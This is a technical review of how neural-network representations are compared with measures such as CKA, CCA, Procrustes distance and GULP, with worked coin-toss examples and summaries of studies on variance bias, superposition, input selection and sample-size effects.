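The average for B with itself is also 625.06, so CKA is 12.5/625.06, or 0.02. Yet the two decoders give the same answer for both tosses, differing only in the size of their outputs. A's output is 100 times B's for the first toss and a hundredth of B's for the second. If we rescaled the outputs to the same length for each target, A and B would score 1 on both tosses. CKA instead normalises once, after averaging, so the size of each output affects the score. A low CKA therefore does not show that linear decoders would give different answers for the two networks.

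### Changing the penalty

Harvey and colleagues consider penalties of the form G = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix and I is the identity. The b term penalises large weights and the a term penalises large outputs. In a brain, the b term could represent the resources needed to maintain strong synapses, and the a term could represent the energy used by activity. Setting a = 1 and b = λ gives ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With a = 1 and b = 0, the penalty applies only to large outputs, and the normalised average is the mean squared CCA correlation when the networks have equal numbers of neurons.

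The table shows how the penalty affects the coin-toss networks. The middle columns give the output size for a toss recorded as 0 or 10 and for one recorded as 0 or 1, when the target is ±1.

| Penalty | Output, large scale | Output, small scale | Score for A and B | Score for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only (CKA) | 25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.99995 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
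| Outputs only (CCA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

With the CCA penalty, the decoders recover both tosses equally well at either scale, so A and B count as identical, while A and C score lower because C lacks one toss. (The score for A and C would usually be 1, but this version divides by √(2 × 1) instead of the smaller number of neurons.) The dispute over whether a measure should ignore every invertible linear map is therefore partly about whether to penalize large decoder weights.

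In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) had already built a measure from ridge regression. They scale each network's total variance to 1, fit a decoder to each, and measure the distance between the two sets of predictions. Harvey and colleagues show that the squared GULP distance, as estimated from a sample, is the average squared distance between decoder outputs, which equals the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of K_X and K_Y. GULP matches CCA at λ = 0, up to a change of scale, and behaves more like CKA as λ grows. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study the corresponding distance with CKA's penalty.

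To test GULP, its developers took 37 image classifiers, gave each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures a random number as its label, and fitted a ridge decoder to every network. They then measured how much the predictions from each pair of networks differed on test images. Whatever λ the decoders used, GULP with the same λ ranked the pairs by this difference more accurately than CKA or CCA did. This supports the theory for random targets, the kind it assumes. In preliminary experiments, GULP failed to predict the differences when the decoders used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a category.

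### Procrustes distance and the number of dimensions

Harvey and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance and the average over decoding tasks constrain each other, though Procrustes distance is not itself such an average. The tightness of the constraint depends on the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a cloud of points effectively fills. If λᵢ is the variance of the i-th principal component, the ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². A cloud with equal variance in k directions has a participation ratio of k. Network A has two components with variances in the ratio 100 to 1, so its participation ratio is 101²/10,001, or 1.02.

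Scale both networks so that K_X and K_Y each have a trace of 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the scaled networks, D the average squared distance between their decoder outputs, and R the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

R is at least 2 under this scaling, so D cannot exceed 2P². A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the decoder outputs are close on average. For the converse, the left-hand side of the bound gives P² ≤ √(RD). If D is 0.01, P is at most 0.38 when R is 2, but it can be as high as 1, out of a maximum of 1.41, when R is 100.

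For example, suppose two networks share one component that holds half of each network's variance. Each network spreads its remaining variance evenly over 50 small components that the other network lacks. Then R = 100, D = 0.01 and P = 1. Their CKA is 0.98, although half of each network's variance lies in directions the other lacks. The 50 small components contribute only 50 × 0.01² = 0.005 to each network's comparison with itself, while the shared component contributes 0.5² = 0.25.

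Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found this asymmetry in practice in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They adjusted artificial data to reach chosen combinations of similarity scores against recordings from a monkey's brain. Data with a high Procrustes similarity always had a high CKA, but Procrustes scores could vary widely among data with a high CKA.

### Arbitrary targets and real tasks

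There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 photographs as +1 or −1, and almost none of them correspond to a useful task. CKA is an average over random labellings of this kind. Real tasks differ because their labels are correlated across inputs. For example, two photographs of dogs get the same label in most tasks.

For any collection of targets z, the average inner product is Tr(K_XK_zK_Y), where K_z is the average of zzᵀ and shows which inputs tend to have similar targets. Harvey and colleagues suggest drawing targets that vary smoothly, so that similar inputs have similar targets. CKA corresponds to the extreme case in which even very similar inputs have unrelated targets. But a researcher who uses another K_z has to decide which inputs count as similar, a choice that CKA appears to avoid.

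A more direct approach is to choose the tasks. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) take two categories, such as cats and dogs, and find the direction that best separates them in each system. They project every image onto that direction and correlate the positions across the two systems. The correlation between the visual areas of two monkeys was 0.57, averaged over pairs of categories and corrected for noise. It averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet, and the networks that classified ImageNet better correlated less with the monkeys. However, the method keeps only 25 principal components before finding the separating direction, so it too can discard a feature with little variance.

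An average can also hide disagreement on a particular task. A poster by Harvey and colleagues about their paper shows two networks with a CKA of 0.7 whose decoder outputs have a cosine of 0.82 for one target and 0.63 for another. The paper therefore gives two further scores, the highest and lowest values of zᵀK_XK_Yz over all targets z of length 1. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K_XK_Y + K_YK_X)/2.

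For A and C, the best case is 625, for the first toss, and the worst case is 0. But the worst case is also 0 when we compare A with itself, because no linear decoder can recover whether the tosses differ. The worst case can never be above 0 for any pair of networks, since centring makes every decoder output 0 for a constant target. A negative value is more informative, because it means that for some target the two outputs tend to point in opposite directions.

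Choosing the target with the greatest distance between outputs avoids this problem, but the size of that distance still depends on the penalty. When the target is the second toss, A outputs ±0.25 and C outputs 0, which is a small difference compared with the outputs of ±25 for the first toss. With the CCA penalty, A outputs ±1 and C outputs 0, so it is obvious that C has lost the second toss.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as this kind of worst case, the greatest distance between predictions over all targets with a mean square of at most 1. But their formula gives only an upper bound on that distance, because the proof takes the maximum separately for each input instead of using one target throughout. If one network keeps only the first toss and another keeps only the second, the formula gives a squared distance of 2 at λ = 0, but no single target produces a squared distance above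 1. GULP as researchers compute it is an average, so it can hide a bad case, as CKA can.

### Features with little variance

Under CKA's penalty, the output for each principal component is proportional to the component's variance, which can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on that component. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It classified new inputs perfectly by either feature, and its final layer used the same kind of linear classifier for both. In the layer before that, the simple feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. By RSA, this network was very similar to networks trained only on the simple feature and very different from those trained only on the nonlinear one.

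Cloos and colleagues found a similar problem with brain recordings. They started with random noise and adjusted it to maximise its CKA with recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. In one dataset, even when CKA was close to 1, a linear decoder identified the monkey's task less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the recordings.

A penalty on large weights makes sense if neurons are noisy, since independent noise in each neuron affects the output in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. But artificial networks usually run without such noise, and their behaviour need not depend on the scale of their representations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that when two networks' final readouts agree, an invertible linear map relates the representations that feed them. Such a map may change CKA even though it leaves CCA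 unchanged.

Training can favour some geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found in *Not all solutions are created equal* that linear networks with one hidden layer can have the same outputs but almost any hidden geometry. If random noise disturbs the weights, though, the networks with the lowest expected error keep both the hidden activations and the readout weights small. These networks all have the same kernel matrix, which the training data determine. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect.

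They also showed that a nonlinear network's hidden activations can change greatly without changing its predictions. They altered the hidden activations of a trained handwritten-digit classifier for 1,024 images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image. Geometry is therefore better evidence about function when we have reason to believe that training kept weights and activations small.

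### How later layers read

The theorem assumes that an experimenter fits a new linear decoder for each target. The network itself may use less information than such a decoder could find, because its next layer has fixed weights. It may also use more, because later layers can compute nonlinear functions.

How well a linear decoder performs can depend on how the experimenter describes a property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes identified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but the conversion is not linear. The survey also describes language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no weighted sum of activations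 rises steadily from Monday to Sunday. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can achieve even when a model stores its features linearly. Measures of usable information account for such differences by specifying which decoders an observer may use.

Similar decoder outputs are also weak evidence that two networks divide the work among their neurons in the same way. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained digit classifiers with an extra objective that made neurons specialise in particular digits. The average CKA between these networks and ordinary classifiers was 0.976, the same as between ordinary classifiers, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. On heavily blurred digits, however, the specialised networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%.

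Successful decoding also does not show that a network uses the decoded information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects. They copied activations from one image into the network's processing of another to see whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, linear probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activations had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, yet replacing the activations could change the prediction.

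## Changes that geometric scores exaggerate or miss

CKA can fall almost to 0 after a change that leaves every output of a network the same, and it can stay close to 1 after a change that removes much of the information a later layer could use. Both errors come from its dependence on variance. Adding a lot of variance lowers the score even if no later layer responds to the change, while a change confined to low-variance components hardly affects the score.

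### Shifting some of the inputs

Suppose a copy of a network differs from the original only in that it shifts its representations of some inputs, all by the same distance and in the same direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to the linear CKA between the original and the copy as that distance grows. Let ρ be the share of inputs that stay in place, and let s be the average of their activation vectors in the original network, after centring. CKA then approaches

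ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖s‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √R

where x runs over all the original activation vectors and R is the participation ratio of the original cloud.

When the shift is large enough, it outweighs every other difference between inputs in the copy. The copy's kernel matrix then depends only on which inputs moved, as if the copy had a single neuron with one value for the moved inputs and another for the rest. As the shift grows, the CKA score approaches the CKA between the original network and that one neuron. This limit is high only if the same division of inputs already accounted for most of the original cloud's variance.

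The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the number of inputs that stayed divided by the number that moved, so it equals 1 when half of them move. The ratio of squared lengths compares the unmoved group's centre with a typical point, using their squared distances from the centre of the whole cloud before the move. The factor √R partly offsets this ratio, because the average squared length in its denominator includes variance from every dimension the cloud fills.

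The limit should be small in practice because the centre of a large, mixed group usually lies close to the centre of the cloud. If we choose the group at random, the limit averages √R/(n − 1) whatever the group's size, which is 0.001 for 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio R of 100. Davari and colleagues also expect a small limit, but they reason that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to shrink both lengths, and shrinking the whole cloud doesn't change the ratio of those lengths.

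In a simulation, Davari's group drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and 10,000 from an identical cube centred 1.1 away along one dimension. As they moved the second cube in a random direction, the CKA between the original and altered sets of points quickly fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes remained separate. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 here, which is the product of ρ/(1 − ρ) (1), the ratio of squared lengths (0.0036) and √R (31).

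CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, except when the kernel's width was only 0.2 times the median distance between points. That exception is not very reassuring, because most pairs of points in 1,000 dimensions are about equally far apart. A kernel this narrow therefore gives nearly every pair a similarity close to 0, which leaves little to compare.

### A single outlier

The theorem also covers changes that move only one input. Suppose 10,000 inputs are spread equally over the four corners of the coin-toss network A, whose cloud is 10 units long. We add a third neuron that outputs zero for every input but one, and give it zero weight in the next layer, so the network's output stays the same. The table shows the CKA between the original network and the enlarged one.

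| Activation of the new neuron for one input | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0.0001 |

The outlier has to be extreme. At a CKA of 0.71, its distance from the cloud is already 50 times the cloud's length. Davari and colleagues also had to move one image a fairly large distance in a real network's representation. But such inputs do occur. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up by Nguyen's group that traced the block structure in large networks to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

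### One classifier for both representations

Davari's group also tested the theorem on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using the layer just before the output and 10,000 training images. A linear classifier fitted to that layer labelled about 91% of the images correctly. The group then moved the layer's representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards 0, but the classifier, without refitting, was more than 90% accurate on both.

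CKA behaves this way because it is defined as an average over decoding tasks. After the move, a decoder with small weights can produce a very large output for the target "moved or not moved", and that target dominates the average. The score therefore reflects a real change in what is easy to decode, but it is a poor measure of whether the network can still distinguish the ten classes.

One response is to compare only nearby points. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) builds on the idea that data often lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), gives each input a nonzero similarity only to its k nearest neighbours and scales the similarities so that every row of the kernel matrix has the same sum. Moving a distant group further away then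 has no effect, as long as every point keeps its neighbours.

When Islam and colleagues repeated the test with two separated clusters, CKA fell as the distance grew, while MKA levelled off at a high value. They also ran the ReSi benchmark of similarity measures, where MKA had the best average rank on vision models, CKA was clearly best on language models, and MKA did about as well as other local measures on graph models. Ordinary CKA restricted to nearest neighbours matched or beat MKA in many cases, so the benefit seems to come mainly from ignoring distant pairs. But a measure that ignores large distances can't show that two groups have moved apart, even when the distance matters to a noisy or heavily penalised decoder.

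### Training a network to produce a chosen CKA map

Researchers often display CKA as a map, a grid with the score for every pair of layers in a network. Davari and colleagues showed that they could largely choose this map. They took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it further to match a target map while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network. The procedure reduced the weight on matching the target if accuracy on validation images dropped too far, and increased it otherwise.

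Researchers could raise the CKA between a network's first and last layers, or between all its layers, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Average accuracy on corrupted versions of the images hardly changed. The researchers also made some CKA maps, which show the similarity between each pair of layers, resemble comical pictures. In wide ResNets, they replaced the block structure with the map of a narrow network, and the new map largely persisted when they ran the networks on medical scans of lymph nodes instead of CIFAR-10 photographs.

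A wide network evidently doesn't need the block structure to perform as it does. The CKA map alone is weak evidence that some layers are redundant, but a separate experiment in which Nguyen's group deleted layers strengthens the case.

Davari's group examined the last hidden layer of the classifier in which they had raised all the scores. They found that the network had met its new objective by pushing a subset of one class away from the other images. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although the network was not explicitly trained to make it.

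Ordinary training has no such objective, so these experiments show that such changes can occur, but not how often they do. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that many applications may never encounter some of these changes. They recommend particular caution when a researcher does not know or control how a model was trained, as with one downloaded from the internet.

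### Rescaled and repeated neurons

Some harmless changes can be made to a network without further training. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives the example of rescaling individual neurons, which doesn't affect the network's output if the next layer's weights cancel the change. The coin-toss networks A and B differ in this way, and their CKA is 0.02.

Copying a neuron can lower CKA even when it doesn't affect the next layer. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. We replace one of them with 100 copies and give each copy a hundredth of the original's outgoing weight. Each neuron in the next layer receives the same total input, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.20, because the copied feature now has 100 times as much variance as any other. With 1,000 copies, CKA falls to 0.11.

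Yamins and Nayebi (2026) show in *Contravariance Theory* that unequal scaling, duplication and redundant features all affect raw linear CKA. They prove that the score can approach 0 even when two networks compute the same function and their neurons match exactly.

Their main argument, however, is that the choice of measure often matters little. The harder a task is, they reason, the fewer ways a network of limited size can solve it, so any two solutions are likely to be similar. They prove that, under certain conditions, if two networks are related by a linear map plus a constant shift at two successive layers, every neuron in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity matters to the task has a counterpart in the other network. For example, if a layer has 500 neurons and the task requires at least 400 of them, at least 80% must have counterparts.

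This is a good argument that linear maps and neuron-by-neuron matching will agree on hard tasks, but it does not extend to raw CKA. For rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of neuron that outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, the theorem counts two neurons as a match even if one is a rescaled version of the other, and it counts duplicates only once. Two networks can therefore match in the theorem's sense and still have a low CKA.

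### More features than neurons

A network may represent more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works best when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

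Suppose each picture shows a cat, a car or a tree, and each of two networks has two neurons. The first network represents the cat, car and tree as (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second represents them as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both identify every picture perfectly, but their CKA is only 0.7 because the first places the car opposite the cat, while the second places the tree there.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive the general result. Let z be a list of n feature values and let a network with m neurons compute y = Az. The dot product between its representations of inputs i and j is zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA records how much the features' directions overlap. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with enough inputs the CKA between networks a and b approaches

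Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²))

The feature values have dropped out. Both networks encode the same features, and the score compares only how those features overlap.

To see how low the score can go, suppose the entries of Aₐ and A_b are independent standard normal random numbers. Tr(GₐG_b) is the sum of the squared entries of A_bAₐᵀ. There are m² entries and their squares average n, so the trace averages m²n. The average of Tr(G²) is mn(m + n + 1) for either matrix. Dividing the first average by the second gives an approximate CKA of m/(m + n + 1), which is close to m/n when there are far more features than neurons.

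The information may still survive. In compressed sensing, a theory of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, recovering n features when k are active at once takes roughly k ln(n/k) neurons, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 features with 32 active, this is about 110 neurons. Two such networks would have a CKA of about 0.10.

Compression causes only part of the shortfall. With as many neurons as features, a random matrix almost always preserves every feature, yet the formula still gives about 0.5. Such a matrix stretches some directions more than others, and CKA is sensitive to that with or without superposition.

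Superposition can also cause CKA to rank pairs of networks incorrectly by similarity. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks that shared between 70% and 100% of their features and varied the size of one network in each pair. Some pairs that shared only some of their features had a higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the latter pairs included a more heavily compressed network.

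To recover the features, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of a larger set of units, only a few of them active at a time. In simulations where the autoencoder learned from the true features, linear regression on the recovered features predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly. Features from autoencoders trained only on activations predicted somewhat less well, but still much better than the raw activations did.

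The group also found higher scores with autoencoders for most pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of image models. This is weaker evidence because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's code, so it is unsurprising that the code predicted them better than a linear map from the raw activations did.

In an earlier paper, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) avoided this problem by training a separate autoencoder for each network. They trained pairs of small networks to encode 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the networks in a pair arranged their shared features differently. Comparing autoencoder units instead of neurons greatly improved the best matching between networks of 16 or 32 neurons, but worsened it for networks of 8 neurons, which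 had fewer features in common.

Results from full-sized image classifiers were also mixed. In a ResNet, autoencoders improved matching in a deep layer but worsened it in an intermediate one, while in a vision transformer they improved it in both. Linear regression from one network's autoencoder units to another's neurons generally did better than regression between neurons. Regression between two sets of autoencoder units usually did worse, perhaps because both autoencoders introduce errors. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders may create new representations instead of recovering existing features. They did not test CKA, and their matching score, unlike CKA, changes when activations are rotated.

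How much superposition lowers CKA in practice depends on how differently real networks arrange their features. Liu and colleagues assume that networks arrange them independently, but note that dedicated neurons consistently encode some visual features across individuals and even species. In their view, CKA and RSA are valid comparisons of activations, but researchers are wrong to interpret the scores as comparisons of features. They also suggest that larger models score as more similar partly because they compress their features less. If so, some of the apparent convergence among large models is due to how they encode features rather than which features they have.

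### Deleting small components

A geometric score can also stay high after a harmful change. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, studied this error in BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes to classify sentence sentiment from what remained. For each similarity measure, they counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random weights.

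| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA rated the damaged layer as more different from the full layer than a retrained layer was, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

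The threshold assumes that differences between training runs are unimportant, which Ding and colleagues question. They took 100 BERT models that shared the same pretraining but were fine-tuned on a reasoning task with different random seeds. The models performed similarly on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences designed to mislead them. Similarity measures computed from ordinary sentences partly tracked the differences in performance on the misleading ones. Some variation between seeds is therefore meaningful, and a similarity measure shouldn't ignore it.

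They then built a broader benchmark. In each test they used the most accurate representation or model as the reference, and checked whether those further from it by a given measure also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
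| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed for later training | Misleading sentences | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds for both stages | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds for both stages | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

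CKA performed best of the three measures when the layers varied and worst when the researchers deleted components. Procrustes distance was close to the best measure in each of the first four tests. None of the three was much use in the last two tests, so switching from CKA to another geometric score won't necessarily reveal a functional difference.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures. This helps only if the measures have different weaknesses. For example, adding RSA with centred squared distances to linear CKA doesn't help, because the two are the same. CCA is a better complement, since a low CKA with a high CCA suggests that the networks differ mainly by a linear map. But even this pair can fail, as it does for network C, which no longer encodes the coin toss.

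### How high a score has to be

Cloos and colleagues, who adjusted random noise until it resembled recordings from monkeys' brains, also calculated how much the scores respond to the loss of a single component. Suppose we replace one principal component of a dataset with noise of the same variance. If λₖ is the variance of that component, the scores between the original and the altered data are approximately

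CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ²

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ

where NBS, normalised Bures similarity, is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance. For example, if one component has half of the variance and ten others have 5% each, replacing one of the ten lowers NBS to 0.95 but CKA only to 0.99. Five sets of brain recordings closely followed both formulas.

As the noise came to resemble the recordings, it acquired their largest components first. A small component appeared at a much lower score when the researchers maximised Procrustes similarity than when they maximised CKA. Converting CKA from a cosine to an angle helped somewhat, because angles change quickly when the cosine is near 1. For example, a CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees. But the conversion cannot change which pair of networks is rated more similar, and the angle between networks A and C is still only 0.6 degrees.

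The experiments also help researchers judge what counts as a high score. For each measure, Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which a decoder could recover most of the task information in the recordings. Within a single dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 for one measure to almost 1 for another. A Procrustes similarity of 0.5 was enough for one dataset, while another required more than 0.8. A score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret until a researcher knows what information a representation with that score can lack.

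### Simple features and complex ones

In the classifier that Lampinen and colleagues described, the simpler of two features accounted for most of the variance, although the classifier used both equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) had already investigated why this happens. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, so both mattered equally to the task.

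Here too, the networks output both features with perfect accuracy. But the first two principal components of the layer before the output split the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature, with almost no sign of the hard one. A researcher looking at these two components could reasonably conclude that the networks had learned only the easy feature.

The order of learning partly explains the gap in variance between the two features. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

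The remaining gap reflects the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check separately for each of the two patterns in which only one is on. These methods produce different intermediate activations. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every pattern of the relevant inputs. They later argued that this variety of methods also spreads a hard feature's variance over more dimensions, in ways that differ between networks.

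A feature's frequency in the training data and its position in the output also affected its variance. The pattern was common across architectures and training methods, although some combinations weakened or reversed it. Where it holds, geometric comparisons are biased towards features that networks learn early and easily.

CKA can score a trained network and an untrained one as similar. Davari's group compared a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and an untrained one with random weights. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA scores with one another. Yet their filters, the small patterns of weights applied across an image, were very different, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful for classification. A likely reason for the high scores is that early layers, trained or not, preserve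 many of the similarities among the images.

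## How the inputs, the sample and the baseline shape the score

A similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the networks, as the high scores of untrained networks suggest. It also depends on how many inputs and neurons the researcher samples, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated networks would score on the same data.

### Features that occur together

Suppose one network has a single neuron that records whether an object is red or green, and another has a single neuron that records whether it is round or long. If we show both networks only tomatoes and cucumbers, every red object is round and every green one is long, so CKA is 1. If we show them equal numbers of tomatoes, cucumbers, red chillies and green apples, colour no longer predicts shape, and CKA is 0. Most real collections fall between these extremes. With 45% tomatoes, 45% cucumbers and 5% each of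 chillies and apples, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.8, and CKA is its square, 0.64.

The networks are the same in all three cases. Measuring information instead of geometry doesn't remove the problem, because if the inputs are only tomatoes and cucumbers, knowing an input's shape adds nothing to knowing its colour.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a high score of this kind a "mimic effect". They demonstrated it with birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles, represented as clusters of points in a two-feature space. One system measured the similarity of two objects by the distance between their points, and the other by the angle between them from the origin. The two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated for birds and bicycles, where distance and angle happened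 to agree, but the correlation was low for dogs and aeroplanes, where they did not. Each pair contains an animal and a vehicle, so a researcher studying how the systems separate living things from objects could reasonably have chosen either pair.

They focus mainly on comparisons of artificial networks with brains, where nobody knows in advance which features either system uses and photographs contain many correlated features. They report the same effects with recordings from primate and human cortex. They accept that many researchers say "similar representations" only as shorthand for similar geometry. But readers often take such a result as evidence of a shared mechanism, and it is weak evidence unless the inputs separate the features the two systems might be using.

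### Stimuli with a symmetry

Inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give the example of four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle loses no information about the stimulus. Subtracting the activations within each opposite pair still gives one coordinate of the stimulus, so a linear decoder can recover the direction exactly.

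The similarity matrix does change, however. Suppose there are four stimuli, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, each stimulus activates a single neuron, and the responses to any two stimuli have a dot product of 0. If we turn the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons, neighbouring stimuli share one of them, and the dot product of their responses is 0.5. The CKA between the two codes is 0.82 for these four stimuli and 0.94 for stimuli all around the circle, so using only these four exaggerates the difference.

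Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a turn never affects performance on a task in which all directions are equivalent, provided the decoder turns too. But the similarity matrix stays the same only if the turn rotates or reflects the activation vectors, which is not generally true of nonlinear codes. They found the same problem in networks trained to encode images. Continued training can also make such a code drift, changing a network's similarity matrix but not its function. If some directions are special in the task, as upright and sideways are in a photograph, the turn can affect performance, and a score should arguably reflect it.

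### Categories and individual images

A collection of photographs usually contains many categories, and any two competent classifiers will separate them. Suppose two networks agree perfectly about ten categories but not at all about how images within a category differ. In each network, half of the variance separates the categories, evenly over nine dimensions, and half separates images within a category, evenly over 100 dimensions. With enough images, CKA is

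(0.5²/9) / (0.5²/9 + 0.5²/100) = 0.92

On images from a single category, it would be 0. CKA again gives little weight to variance that is spread over many dimensions.

*Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to a 2026 competition on comparing representations, found evidence of this in real image models. The models most similar by CKA were those with the lowest capacity. According to the paper, small models lack room for idiosyncratic representations and learn only the category structure that any competent classifier learns. When the images showed only breeds of dog, differences between architectures became visible. This dog-only test is more direct than the capacity comparison, because low-capacity models may also differ from large ones in other ways.

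The choice of categories can affect a score more than the difference a researcher wants to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels, which have a known arrangement based on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They used RSA to measure how well 27 representations of speech reproduced this arrangement in 15 languages. Pretrained audio models scored 0.0545 higher than simple descriptions of the sound spectrum. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping the number fixed, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. Going from five vowel categories to 28 moved it by only 0.005. These choices changed the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models.

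### Why few inputs raise the score

With only two inputs, any two networks that distinguish them have a CKA of 1, because two points can form only one shape. A weaker form of this upward bias appears whenever a layer has many neurons relative to the number of inputs.

The cause is the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which holds each input's similarity to itself. Suppose the activations of P neurons are independent random numbers with a variance of 1. An input's dot product with itself is then about P, while its dot product with another input is typically about √P in size, positive or negative. CKA multiplies matching entries, so the diagonal contributes about P² per row. When a network is compared with itself on n inputs, the other n − 1 entries in each row add only about nP. If P is much larger than n, the diagonals dominate both kernel matrices, and they are nearly the same for any two networks.

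*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites an approximation for the CKA score between unrelated random matrices. When both have P neurons and n inputs, it reduces to P/(P + n + 1). For 1,000 inputs, it gives the following scores.

| Neurons in each network | CKA of unrelated random activations |
|---|---|
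| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |

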